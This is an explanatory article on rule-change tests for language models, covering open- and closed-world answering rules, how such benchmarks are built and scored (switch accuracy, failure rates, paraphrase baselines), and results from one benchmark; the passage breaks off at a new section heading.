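# Rule-change tests: do language models' answers follow when the instructed answering rule changes?

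## What is an answering rule, and why change it?

A rule-change test evaluates a language model, a program that generates text in reply to a written prompt. The tester gives the model the same question and facts twice, changing only the stated rule for turning the facts into an answer. The tester chooses rules that call for different answers, so a model that gives the same answer both times got at least one wrong.

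The method relies on the fact that a question and a set of facts often do not settle the correct answer by themselves. Suppose a railway timetable lists trains at 9:45 and 10:45, with nothing in between, and a traveller asks, "Is there a 10:15 train?" If the timetable is complete, the answer is "no". If it is incomplete, perhaps because it covers only one of the two companies that use the line, the answer is "unknown". The question and the listed departures are the same in both cases, but a gap in the list means something different.

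An answering rule is a stated convention that determines which answer is correct, given the question and the available facts. People rarely need to state one because they can usually tell what kind of source they are using. A traveller, for example, assumes that a printed platform timetable lists every train and that a friend's recollection may leave some out. A language model may have only the text of the prompt, and a bare list of departure times looks the same whether or not it omits any trains, so a tester who wants one correct answer has to state the rule.

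The rule matters only when a question asks about a train the timetable doesn't list. The answer to "Is there a 9:45 train?" is "yes" under either rule, because the timetable lists that train.

### Open and closed worlds

Database researchers faced this problem decades before anyone tested language models on it. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the two readings of a gap the names still used today. He presented the work at a workshop in Toulouse in November 1977, but later authors often date it to 1978, when it was published as a chapter of the book *Logic and Data Bases*.

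Under the open-world assumption (OWA), a statement that the database neither contains nor implies counts as unknown. Under the closed-world assumption (CWA), it counts as false. Reiter illustrates the CWA with an example similar to the timetable. He finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, so he concludes that the flight does not connect them. A database can also imply a statement without containing it. If it states that all flights from Boston to Los Angeles serve meals and lists a particular flight on that route, then it implies that this flight serves a meal, and that statement counts as true under both assumptions.

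A second example of Reiter's uses a small database of who teaches whom, with four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). It records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If the question is who does not teach B, the answer under the CWA is c and d, but the answer under the OWA is an empty list, because the database contains no statement that anybody does *not* teach B. Reiter calls the empty list counterintuitive. To return c and d under the OWA, the database would need explicit negative entries, and a full set would have eight, compared with four positive entries. The imbalance is generally far larger in real databases, which is why people leave the negative facts out.

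Reiter points out that treating missing facts as false assumes total knowledge of the domain. If the keeper of the database does not know whether a teaches C and leaves the pair out, a query about it will return "no", even though the keeper does not know the answer.

Closed-world answers are also provisional. *Foundations of Knowledge Representation* (Rudolph, 2024), a set of university lecture slides, lists early-afternoon departures from the London airports, none of them to Shanghai. Under the CWA, we conclude that no such flight exists, but adding one to the list would overturn that conclusion. The CWA can also produce contradictions. Suppose we know only that either the 10:15 or the 10:30 train will run tomorrow. We can't prove that either particular train will run, so the CWA makes both claims false, which contradicts what we know. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent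 "Horn" database, a large and common type whose statements never offer a choice between positive facts. This result is useful to test-builders because an item with contradictory facts has no correct answer to grade against. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), a set of test questions about missing information, keeps to simple rules of this kind.

Neither of the two assumptions is right in general. Imielinski (1999), in a review of *On Closed World Data Bases*, credits Reiter with observing that they are equally reasonable ways to interpret a database's contents. Doing and Wisnesky (2024), in *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web*, write that people who publish data on the web in a form that software can reason over have long disputed which assumption to use. Their first response is that Reiter settled the matter in 1977: you pick the reading you want and convert the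 query accordingly.

That is fair as logic, but anyone who has to act on the answer will want the choice to match the source. An early example is the program described in *CLARE* (Alshawi, Carter and colleagues, 1992), which answered English questions from a database of project payments. In a sample session, a user asks how many payments were made on one project in 1990, and the program returns 45. When the user asks about 1991, it returns 10 and warns that the response may rest on incomplete information, because the database was complete only up to 1 April 1991. The program could safely treat a payment missing from the 1990 records as never made, but not one missing from late 1991, so its designers wrote the cut-off date into its rules to let it distinguish the two cases.

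### Other rules that tests change

Missing information is the cleanest case, but an answering rule can govern other parts of an answer.

One such rule sets when to abstain, or decline to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists several national exams that deduct marks for wrong answers or once did, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, and proposes putting the same kind of rule into prompts. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the instruction is to answer only when more than 90 per cent confident, because a wrong answer loses nine points, a correct answer earns one and "I don't know" earns nothing. A candidate who is 70 per cent sure should answer if wrong answers lose no points but abstain under the 90 per cent rule, even though their knowledge is the same in both cases.

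Another kind of rule sets which label or option to output. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, pair an ordinary instruction with a conflicting one. Under the conflicting instruction, the model must choose an incorrect option instead of the correct one, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum. The underlying problem stays the same, so a model that can work out that the answer is 12 only has to double it and output 24.

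Tests can also change the rules of the task itself. For example, five plus seven is written 12 in base ten and 13 in base nine, and a chess move that is legal under the usual rules may be illegal in a variant where bishops move like knights. Wrong answers are harder to interpret in these tests because the new rule changes the steps needed to reach the answer. Someone who gets a long sum wrong in base nine may have ignored the change of base, or may be bad at carrying in base nine.

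### What a single rule hides

A benchmark is a standard set of questions with agreed answers, which researchers use to compare models. Most benchmarks apply one answering rule throughout. Belardinelli and colleagues criticize recent tests of logical reasoning for this, because most of them treat missing statements in only one way.

The rule for when to abstain is also often unstated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviews ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine of them grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading a guess never scores worse than an abstention, so the rule amounts to "make your best guess", whether or not the prompt says so. According to the same paper, earlier research on penalties for wrong answers did not usually help, because it mostly left the penalties out of the instructions.

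A model's default rule is the answering rule it tends to apply when no other is stated, or even when another is stated. The term describes a pattern in the answers, not a process inside the model. If a model answers "unknown" whenever a fact is missing, it gets every question about a missing fact right on a benchmark that uses the OWA throughout. It would give the same answers if the tester deleted the rule from the prompt or replaced it with the opposite rule, so its score doesn't show whether it used the instruction or merely happened to agree with it. The same problem arises with "choose the correct option", which a model trained on ordinary multiple-choice questions would probably do without being told. If the tester changes the rule, a model that uses the instruction should answer differently from one that keeps applying its default.

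A model needs a default rule for prompts that don't say how to treat missing facts, and for most purposes "choose the correct option" is the default a user would want. The default causes problems when a user has good reason to state a different rule. Belardinelli and colleagues give the example of a software service awaiting release. Its record shows that it passed its tests but doesn't mention whether it has approval to go live. If the register of approvals is complete, the missing entry means there is no approval, and the request should be refused. If the register is partial, the assistant should find out whether the service has been approved. An assistant that reads every gap as "unknown" will keep asking for information it already has, while one that reads every gap as "no" will refuse services whose approval is recorded in another file. Either could do well on a benchmark that treats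 gaps the same way.

### Rule changes and paraphrases

Rule-change tests are easy to confuse with paraphrase tests, in which researchers reword a prompt without changing its meaning, so the model's answer should stay the same. A rule-change test changes the meaning of the instruction, so the answer should change too, at least on questions where the two rules require different answers.

You can't tell which sort of test it is from how much of the text changes. Adding "we know of" to the end of "This timetable lists every train" turns a complete list into a possibly incomplete one. "No train runs except those below" states the same rule as the original sentence but shares almost no words with it.

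The table below sets these three sentences against three imaginary models, each answering the question about the 10:15 train.

| Sentence in the prompt | Correct answer | Model that follows the stated rule | Model that reads every gap as "no" | Model thrown off by any new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This timetable lists every train." | no | no | no | no |
| "No train runs except those below." | no | no | no | unknown |
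| "This timetable lists every train we know of." | unknown | unknown | no | unknown |

A paraphrase test compares the first two rows. The model that reads every gap as "no" passes it, as it would pass any test that rewards unchanged answers. The same model fails a rule-change test, which compares the first and third rows. The last model passes the rule-change test by luck, since its answer would have changed whatever the new sentence meant, and only its failure on the paraphrase test shows this. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of rule-following until the tester knows how often the model's answers change for no good reason.

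Some designs allow both comparisons. For each task, Farajidizaji and Raina write three versions of the ordinary instruction and three of the conflicting one, and keep the rest of the prompt the same. The answer should stay the same between two versions of the same instruction and change between an ordinary version and a conflicting one. An exception arises when the instruction is to choose an incorrect option out of four. Three options are then acceptable, so a model may pick B under one wording and D under another and be right both times. When the instruction is to give the opposite sentiment or double the sum, only one answer is correct, so if the answers differ between wordings, at least one of them is wrong.

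## How is a rule-change test built and scored?

A rule-change test needs an input that stays the same, at least two answering rules, and a correct answer for every pairing of input and rule. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, give a notation that fits nearly all such tests. They treat a task as a function

f_w : X → Y

which turns an input x into an output y under a "world" w. The world is the set of conditions under which someone performs the task, so it includes the answering rule. For the timetable, x is the list of departures plus the question "Is there a 10:15 train?", and w is either "the list is complete" or "the list is partial". The output f_w(x) is "no" if the list is complete and "unknown" if it is partial.

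In this notation, a rule-change test fixes x and varies w, the reverse of an ordinary benchmark. Wu and colleagues call the usual conditions the default world and any departure from them a counterfactual world. A counterfactual world can be one the model has already seen. Base nine, for example, counts as counterfactual because most text assumes base ten. Their prompts describe the task and input in one part and the world in another, and the tester changes only the second part.

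### Writing the prompts and computing the answers

Belardinelli and colleagues give the model some facts, some if-then rules and a statement to judge as true, false or unknown. In their example of the service awaiting release, the if-then rule is that a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The prompt versions differ only in the paragraph that names the assumption and the line that lists which kinds of fact are complete. Even the open-world version explains how to treat a complete kind of fact, but its list of complete kinds reads "none". This keeps the versions very similar in length and wording.

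A program then works out the correct answers. It applies the if-then rules until nothing new follows, and labels the statement true if it is among the results. Otherwise, it labels the statement false if the prompt explicitly denies it. If neither applies, the program uses the answering rule. Besides the open-world and closed-world assumptions, the test includes a local closed-world assumption (LCWA), which gives "false" if the statement belongs to a kind of fact declared complete, and "unknown" otherwise. The designers leave out statements that the prompt both implies and denies, because the correct answer would depend on how the conflict is resolved.

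Other tests take their answers from an existing benchmark. *KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) starts from multiple-choice questions with known answers and adds an instruction, such as to print the correct answer backwards or to add one to it if it is a number. A program can compute the new answer from the old one, but only if the instruction is unambiguous. The researchers therefore rewrote each instruction until each researcher got the same output when following it by hand.

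### Core items and control items

A core item is one whose correct answer, f_w(x), changes with the rule w, while a control item has the same correct answer under every rule tested. In the program just described, any statement that the prompt implies or denies is a control item, because the program labels it before reaching the answering rule. In the timetable example, the 10:15 question is a core item and the 9:45 question is a control item.

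The same question can be a core item in one test and a control in another. Two plus three is 5 in both base ten and base nine, so it is a control item in a test that switches between those bases. It is a core item in a test that switches between base ten and base four, where the answer is 11.

A model could get every core item about the timetable right without reading the timetable, by answering "no" whenever the prompt calls the list complete and "unknown" whenever the prompt calls it partial. Control items, such as the 9:45 question, catch this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which adapted software testing methods to language models, distinguishes invariance tests, where an edit should not change the answer, from directional expectation tests, where it should change the answer in a specified way. Control items serve as invariance tests and core items as directional expectation tests. Murthy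 and colleagues use the same instructions for their control and core items. For example, if the instruction is to add one to a numerical answer and the correct option is "none of these", the model should print that option unchanged.

Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Which Differences Matter?*, make the facts matter within the core items themselves. They combine two rules with two sets of facts and choose them so that the correct answers, a and b, form this pattern:

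| | First set of facts | Second set of facts |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | a | b |
| Second rule | b | a |

A model that ignores the rule can get at most two of the four right, and so can a model that ignores the facts. In one example, two versions of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model each got two right. The original version picked the same option all four times, while a version with extra training changed its answer when the facts changed but never when the rule changed.

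### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, each posed under two rules, and 40 of them are core items and 60 are control items. A model that always applies the first rule gets all 120 answers to the control items right. It gets the 40 core items right under the first rule and wrong under the second. Its overall accuracy is 160 out of 200, or 80 per cent, although it has never used the second rule. If only 10 of the 100 scenarios were core items, the same model would score 95 per cent.

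Switch accuracy is the share of scenarios that a model answers correctly under every rule tested. On the 40 core scenarios, this model's switch accuracy is 0 out of 40. The tester has to calculate it on core scenarios alone, because over all 100 scenarios the controls would raise it to 60 per cent. Belardinelli and colleagues report that a strategy that always reads gaps in one fixed way scores 70 per cent overall and zero on core switch accuracy. They also report 90 per cent overall and zero core switch accuracy for a second fixed strategy, but those two figures are incompatible. Their test has 960 answers, and zero core switch accuracy means at least one error in each of the 192 core scenarios, so at most 768 answers, or 80 per cent, can be correct.

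Scoring related items together is older than rule-change tests. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) groups slightly different inputs into a "contrast set" and gives credit only if the model gets every one right. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) pairs, for example, a question asking which of two plant genera, Marsilea or Brabejum, has more species with one asking which has fewer. A model that has only learned to associate "Marsilea" with "more" gets just one of the two questions right, so the pair is marked wrong.

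An all-or-nothing score heavily penalises ordinary mistakes, though. A model that follows every rule but gets a random tenth of its answers wrong would have a switch accuracy of about 81 per cent with two rules and 73 per cent with three. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* therefore works out which joint scores are possible at a given accuracy. For example, if a model answers 40 core items under two rules and gets 64 of the 80 answers right, its switch accuracy is 60 per cent when the 16 errors all fall on different items and 80 per cent when they fall two per item.

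Lai and colleagues made a similar comparison on real results. Their specially trained model answered 53 per cent of individual items correctly, but got all four items right in only 13.2 per cent of sets. To see whether that was unusually low, they shuffled the model's answers among comparable items 1,000 times. On average, 12.2 per cent of the shuffled sets were entirely correct, and the figure was usually between 10.1 and 14.4 per cent. The model's 13.2 per cent was therefore about what you would expect from its accuracy on individual items. A low switch accuracy shows that a model is unreliable across the rules, but you have to look at its errors to find out whether it ignored one of them.

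### The instruction-following failure rate

Farajidizaji and Raina look directly for answers that stay the same. Their instruction-following failure rate (IFFR) starts with the items a model answers correctly under the standard instruction and gives the share of these on which the model repeats that answer when told to give another. If y is the original correct answer, s the model's answer under the standard instruction and c its answer under the conflicting one, then

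IFFR = P(c = y | s = y) = (number of items where s = y and c = y) ÷ (number of items where s = y).

A high IFFR is bad. The formula leaves out items the model can't solve because a model can't repeat a correct answer it never found. Suppose two models both ignore an instruction to double the answer to a sum, and one solves 20 sums out of 100 while the other solves 90. Both have an IFFR of 100 per cent. If we instead counted how often each gave the correct undoubled answer across all 100 sums, we would get 20 and 90 per cent, and the weaker model would look much more obedient.

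Excluding items can leave few to score. The smallest model that Farajidizaji and Raina tested solved under 9 per cent of one set of 180 arithmetic problems, so its IFFR on that set is calculated from about 16 problems.

A more serious weakness is that IFFR counts any answer other than the original as following the instruction. If a model responds to "choose an incorrect option" by picking one of four options at random, its IFFR will be about 25 per cent, which looks like fairly good compliance. With two sentiment labels, random answers give about 50 per cent. In the arithmetic test, a model told to double the original answer of 12 could return 7 without being counted as failing, because the researchers compare its output only with 12, not with 24.

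Their way of reading multiple-choice answers adds to the problem. They take whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model scores highest as the next piece of text, rather than letting it write a reply. This avoids having to interpret free text, but a model that was about to refuse or write nonsense still gets recorded as choosing a letter.

The remedy is to compute the answer the new instruction requires and compare the output with it. Murthy and colleagues do this, and also work out in advance what the likely mistakes would look like. Suppose a question has the options 12, 18, 20 and 25, the correct answer is 12, and the instruction is to add one to the correct answer. The table compares the two ways of scoring, assuming the model chose 12 under the standard instruction.

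| Output | Likely explanation | IFFR | Comparison with the required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | right option, instruction applied | following | correct |
| 12 | right option, instruction ignored | failure | instruction-following error |
| 19 | wrong option, instruction applied | following | knowledge error |
| 18 | wrong option, instruction ignored | following | both kinds of error |
| 40 | unclear | following | unclassified error |

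Murthy and colleagues could classify roughly 80 per cent of errors automatically this way, and they suspect that many of the rest are severe failures to follow the instruction.

Lai and colleagues also credit only changes to the required answer. They gave Jev, a commercial decision service, a table of the values it needed, then changed the values so that a different option was correct. Jev chose the correct option with the original table in 282 of 320 cases. With the altered table, it switched to the newly correct option in 243 of those 282, or 86 per cent. Like IFFR, this figure excludes cases the system got wrong originally, but a random change of answer would rarely count as a success.

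### Checking that the model has taken in the rule

A model that gives a wrong answer under a new rule may have misapplied the rule or may not have understood it. To distinguish these cases, Wu and colleagues add a comprehension check, a much simpler question under the same description of the world. They write it as another function g_w and choose an input for which the two worlds give different answers.

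To check that a model has registered the change to base nine in an addition task, the researchers ask it for the next integer after a given one. The integer after 18 is 19 in base ten but 20 in base nine, which has no digit 9. The model passes if it carries whenever a digit would pass 8, and not otherwise. In chess with the knights and bishops swapped, they ask where those pieces start. When the task is to write code that draws an object upside down, they also ask for a straight line at the top of the canvas and look at whether it comes out flipped.

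If a model passes the check but fails the task, we can rule out that it overlooked or completely misunderstood the new rule. It had trouble applying the rule to the harder problem. If it fails the check too, we can't tell whether it could have done the task. Wu and colleagues argue that some drops in accuracy are so large, from near-perfect to near-zero, that they strongly suggest a method tied to the default world even when the model fails the check. But the size of the drop isn't enough to show this, because a model that overlooked the change of base and kept adding perfectly in base ten would also score near zero. Their observation that models sometimes pass the check in the default world and fail it in the counterfactual one is stronger evidence, since it shows that the check itself was not too hard.

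Wu and colleagues call their checks heuristic because they judged by intuition which questions were simpler. Passing a check shows only that the model can use the rule in a short answer, and the model may still revert to base ten partway through a long sum. For missing information, a suitable check would be "If a train is not on this timetable, does it run?" A model that answers "no" to this, but "unknown" when asked about the 10:15, has understood the rule but failed to apply it.

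### How often do answers change anyway?

Comprehension checks help explain why an answer stays the same. When an answer changes, the tester has to consider whether any rewording of the prompt would have changed it. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in studies that alter one detail of a prompt and attribute any change in the output to that detail.

One study used 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, after removing cases where the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed 14.9 per cent of the answers from a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1 per cent, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. The difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.272), meaning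 that a difference at least this large would arise about 27 per cent of the time if the gender swap had no extra effect. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4 per cent of its answers after the swap and 6.0 per cent after the paraphrase (p = 0.038), so it showed a small effect beyond that of rewording.

Any edit that changes a patient's gender in a prompt, such as replacing the pronouns or adding the line "patient gender: female", also changes the wording in its own way, and the model may react to either change. Researchers in causal inference call such an edit a compound treatment.

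Yang and colleagues measure how much the wording contributes by using a paraphrase baseline, which is how often answers change when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. An effect counts only if it exceeds that baseline. The rewording has to be about as large as the edit under test. As they raised the share of paraphrased tokens (words or pieces of words) in a set of medical prompts from 5 to 60 per cent, the share of changed answers on one question rose from 6 to 14 per cent. For each gender swap, they therefore had another language model write a paraphrase that changed almost exactly the same share of tokens.

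Running the same prompt several times is easier than building a paraphrase baseline, but it isn't an adequate substitute. In a second medical dataset, the researchers tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit changed the output more than repeated runs did, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was not significant against the paraphrase baseline. But the dataset had only 100 patient descriptions, so the test could have missed modest effects.

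Counting changed answers also wastes information. If the probability a model gives to "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, its answer is still "yes" and the count records nothing. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities item by item. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For the probabilities P before the edit and Q after it, with M as their average,

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M).

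JSD runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones, and is about 0.02 in this example. In the researchers' simulations, it reliably detected moderate effects that counts of changed answers mostly missed. JSD requires access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide, and it suits questions with fixed options better than open-ended ones.

JSD measures how far the probabilities moved, but not in which direction. When Yang and colleagues had reason to expect a particular direction, they used a regression to estimate the shift that way. In one test, they asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but the regression showed that making the subject female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, multiplying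 the odds by roughly 0.6.

### Using the baseline in rule-change tests

In the MedQA study the correct answer never changed, so every changed answer showed unwanted sensitivity. On the core items of a rule-change test, the answer has to change, usually to one particular answer. Yang and colleagues tested a similar case by swapping the patient's gender as before but asking "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87 per cent of cases for an 8-billion-parameter model and 96 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter model, which was 84 and 96 percentage points above the paraphrase baseline. When a model responds strongly to the change being tested, its sensitivity to wording hardly affects the result.

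The baseline matters more when scores are low. A model that ignores the answering rule might still change 14 per cent of its answers after any rewording. Its switch accuracy on core items could then be 14 per cent at most, and only if every change was from one correct answer to the other. Sensitivity to wording could therefore account for a switch accuracy of 8 per cent but not for one of 70 per cent. It affects IFFR more, because any change of answer lowers IFFR. The same model could have an IFFR of 86 per cent without ever following the instruction. The effect can be much larger in practice. Farajidizaji and Raina found that one model's IFFR on financial sentences averaged 57 per cent over three pairs of wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points.

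In a rule-change test, the paraphrase rewords the rule itself, so it can easily change the rule by accident, as "every train we know of" does. Yang and colleagues note that a paraphrase that alters the meaning makes the baseline too high, so a real effect may not exceed it. Lai and colleagues reduce this risk by writing their arithmetic rules from fixed templates and checking that each rewording translates back into the original formula. They found that Jev still changed its answers more often between equivalent wordings than between repeats of identical text. Belardinelli and colleagues did not test paraphrases, so their results don't show how much sensitivity to wording contributes to the lower switch accuracies.

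Because the tester knows which answer the new rule requires, the model's probabilities can also show whether it moved towards that answer. In the timetable example, the tester could compare the odds of "no" against "unknown" when the list is partial and when it is complete. A model might answer "unknown" both times, even though the odds of "no" triple when the list is complete. This would count as a failure under switch accuracy, although the new rule had shifted the model's probabilities in the required direction.

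## Do models follow a switch between open-world and closed-world rules?

Language models learned to apply each assumption separately several years before anyone tested whether they could switch between them on request. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained RoBERTa, an early language model, to read small sets of facts and if-then rules in simple English and label statements as true or false, using the CWA throughout. In one example, Bob is big and round, and anyone who is young and round is kind. Nothing in the text implies that Bob is young, so the correct label for "Bob is kind" is "false". The trained model got about 99 per cent of new questions right.

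Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, added a version of the dataset that uses the OWA and has a third label, "unknown". They trained a larger model to give an answer and a proof together, and its answers were 99.6 per cent correct under the CWA and 99.7 per cent under the OWA. But its input contained only a question, facts and if-then rules, so the model had to learn which assumption applied from its training examples, not from an instruction. The open-world version also includes explicit negative facts, which the closed-world version leaves out as redundant, so the two datasets differ in more than the answering rule.

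The same paper describes a second design, in which the model only draws conclusions, one step at a time, until it finds no more. A program then searches the results for the statement being tested or its negation. If it finds neither, it returns "unknown" under the OWA and, for a positive statement, "false" under the CWA. This design was about as accurate as the first, but the program, rather than the model, applied the answering rule to the final question.

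So a model can learn either rule almost perfectly if every training example uses it. That doesn't show whether a model will switch rules when a sentence in the prompt changes.

### How *ClosureBench* determines the correct answer

Belardinelli and colleagues tested this by giving each model the same facts under the OWA, the CWA and the LCWA, with the rule written out in the prompt.

A statement such as "Service F has deployment approval" combines a kind of fact (having deployment approval) with a particular thing (Service F). Let P be the kind of fact, e the thing and q = P(e) the statement the model has to judge. Each scenario has a set of stated facts F⁺, a set of explicit denials F⁻ and a set of if-then rules R. The prompt also lists the kinds of fact for which the record is complete, and C stands for that list. Cl_R(F⁺) is the set of everything the prompt states or implies. The grading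 program takes these steps in order:

1. If q is in Cl_R(F⁺), the answer is "true".
2. Otherwise, if q is in F⁻, the answer is "false".
3. Otherwise, q is missing. The answer is "unknown" under the OWA and "false" under the CWA. Under the LCWA, it is "false" if P is in C and "unknown" if it isn't.

The three rules differ only in the list C. If C is empty, the LCWA gives the same answers as the OWA, and if C contains every kind of fact, it gives the same answers as the CWA. The prompts include the list in all three cases, so a model could get every item right by checking the list, without knowing the names of the assumptions.

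Service F is awaiting release. Its record contains only the fact that it passed its unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of code), and the model has to judge the statement "Service F may deploy to production". The if-then rule also requires approval, which isn't in the record, so the rule doesn't establish that Service F may deploy. No entry denies it either, so the program reaches step 3.

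| Answering rule | Kinds of fact on the list of complete kinds | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| OWA | none | unknown |
| CWA | all five kinds in the scenario | false |
| LCWA | deployment approval; permission to deploy | false |

Under the LCWA, the answer is "false" because permission to deploy is on the list. If the list contained only deployment approval, the program would conclude that Service F has no approval but would still label "may deploy" as unknown, because the if-then rule gives one way to get permission and does not exclude others. Many people would instead answer "no", reasonably guessing that approval is the only way. The Service F item avoids this disagreement by listing both kinds of fact as complete.

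### The scenarios and the models

The benchmark has 320 scenarios from eight settings, including hospital access, finance controls and library services. Of these, 192 are core scenarios and 128 are controls. The prompt states or implies the statement in 64 of the controls and explicitly denies it in the other 64. Each scenario appears with three rules, for a total of 960 prompts.

Belardinelli and colleagues tested six models from three developers: DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, Mistral Small 2603 and Medium 3.5, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. They ran the whole test three times on each model, with the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, set to zero. Each model had to return "true", "false" or "unknown" with a short rationale, and a reply that the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong.

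Average overall accuracy ranged from 71.18 to 99.86 per cent, and core switch accuracy from 18.23 to 99.31 per cent. The last two columns of the table cover only the core items under the LCWA, scored separately by whether the kind of fact in question was on the list.

| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Core switch accuracy (%) | LCWA, kind on the list: correct answer "false" (%) | LCWA, kind not on the list: correct answer "unknown" (%) |
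|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86 | 99.31 | 99.65 | 100.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59 | 78.47 | 56.95 | 100.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61 | 77.43 | 62.15 | 100.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31 | 68.75 | 49.65 | 100.00 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 80.38 | 27.60 | 31.60 | 31.25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18 | 18.23 | 4.51 | 52.43 |

Judging from the published percentages, each of the six models got at least 97 per cent of the control scenarios right under all three rules. The models could therefore read the facts, apply simple if-then rules and notice explicit denials. Nearly all their errors were about missing facts.

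The models' easy success on the controls also inflates their scores for individual rules. Accuracy across all scenarios ranged from 87.19 to 100 per cent under the OWA and from 69.27 to 99.69 per cent under the CWA. If the model with 69.27 per cent got all the controls right, it got only about half of the core items right. On the same assumption, the model with 87.19 per cent got 79 per cent of the core items right.

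Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the test items are mostly clear and correctly labelled. As Belardinelli and colleagues point out, it would probably have made more errors otherwise. Maverick's score also doesn't fit a simple pattern of newer models doing better, because Meta released it in 2025, before the DeepSeek and Mistral models in the test. Scout, a smaller model from the same family, performed worst, and the results don't explain why the two differ so much.

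### What a model could score without following the rule

A useful baseline for the overall scores is a model that gets the controls right and answers "unknown" whenever a fact is missing, whichever rule applies. It gets all 384 control answers right, all 192 core answers under the OWA and none under the CWA. Its score under the LCWA depends on how many of the 192 core items have "unknown" as the correct answer. The published percentages fit an even split, so it would get 96 right. Its total would then be 672 out of 960, or exactly 70 per cent.

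Always answering "false" gives the same total, because the model gains 192 answers under the CWA and loses 192 under the OWA. A third strategy in the table follows the OWA and CWA but treats every LCWA prompt as if its list were empty.

| How the strategy treats missing facts | Controls (of 384) | OWA core (of 192) | CWA core (of 192) | LCWA core (of 192) | Overall accuracy | Core switch accuracy |
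|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unknown" | 384 | 192 | 0 | 96 | 70% | 0% |
| Always "false" | 384 | 0 | 192 | 96 | 70% | 0% |
| Correct under OWA and CWA; always "unknown" under LCWA | 384 | 192 | 192 | 96 | 90% | 50% |

Belardinelli and colleagues' 70 per cent baseline is sound, but the baseline they report with 90 per cent overall accuracy and zero core switch accuracy is impossible. They may have had the third strategy in mind and reported the wrong switch accuracy for it. A strategy that ignores only the LCWA list scores exactly 90 per cent overall, but its core switch accuracy is 50 per cent, because it gets all three answers right in the 96 core scenarios where the LCWA answer is "unknown". Treating every LCWA prompt as closed-world would give the same two figures, so they may have meant that strategy instead.

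Llama 4 Scout's 71.18 per cent is barely better than a model could score by ignoring the answering rule. DeepSeek V4 Flash's 90.31 per cent is about what a model could score by ignoring the list in every LCWA prompt. Flash got about half of the "false" items under the LCWA right, so it did not ignore the list, but it lost about as many points under the other two rules as it gained on those items.

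### Why the local rule is harder

Under LCWA, the middle three models, Mistral Medium, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash, correctly answered "unknown" every time the kind of fact was not on the list. When it was on the list and the correct answer was "false", they were right only 50 to 62 per cent of the time, and their usual mistake was to answer "unknown".

This mistake accounts for almost all of Mistral Medium's errors. Its percentages correspond to 127 errors in 2,880 answers over the three runs, and 124 of them were on LCWA items where it should have answered "false". It failed 124 core scenarios in total, so every scenario it failed included this mistake. The DeepSeek models' errors were more spread out. The same mistake made up 109 of V4 Pro's 184 errors and 145 of V4 Flash's 279.

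Mistral Medium clearly had the two abilities that these items require. It almost always answered "false" about missing facts when the prompt declared every kind of fact complete, and it always answered "unknown" when the relevant kind was not on the list of complete kinds. But it often failed to find the relevant kind on a partial list and act on it. The wording of the prompt is unlikely to be the cause, because every version explains that a missing fact of a complete kind is false and that this "does not require an explicit negative fact".

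The format may have contributed. The prompt mentions the answer before the rationale, so a model that replies in that order, without reasoning beforehand, answers before writing anything about the list. This matters less under the CWA, because one sentence in the prompt declares everything complete and the model has nothing to look up.

Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout had a different problem. Mistral Small's percentage scores on the "false" and "unknown" items add up to only 63, and Scout's to 57. A model that ignored the list and chose randomly between "false" and "unknown" for missing facts would total about 100, however often it chose each. For example, if it answered "false" 30 per cent of the time, it would get about 30 per cent of the "false" items right and 70 per cent of the "unknown" items. Either Mistral Small and Scout gave a substantial number of "true" or unreadable answers,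 or they tended to treat the wrong kinds of fact as complete. Belardinelli and colleagues report that both models sometimes did the latter, but their percentages don't show how often.

The researchers repeated the test at temperature 1, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Core switch accuracy changed by less than two points for four models, but it fell from 68.75 to 59.20 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 77.43 to 61.11 per cent for V4 Pro. The extra randomness must have made these two models get items wrong that they had answered correctly at temperature zero, mostly core items other than the "false" items under the LCWA. Flash did slightly better on those "false" items at the higher temperature, and Pro's score on them fell by under six points, which could account for only about three points of the drop in its core switch accuracy.

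### From answers to actions

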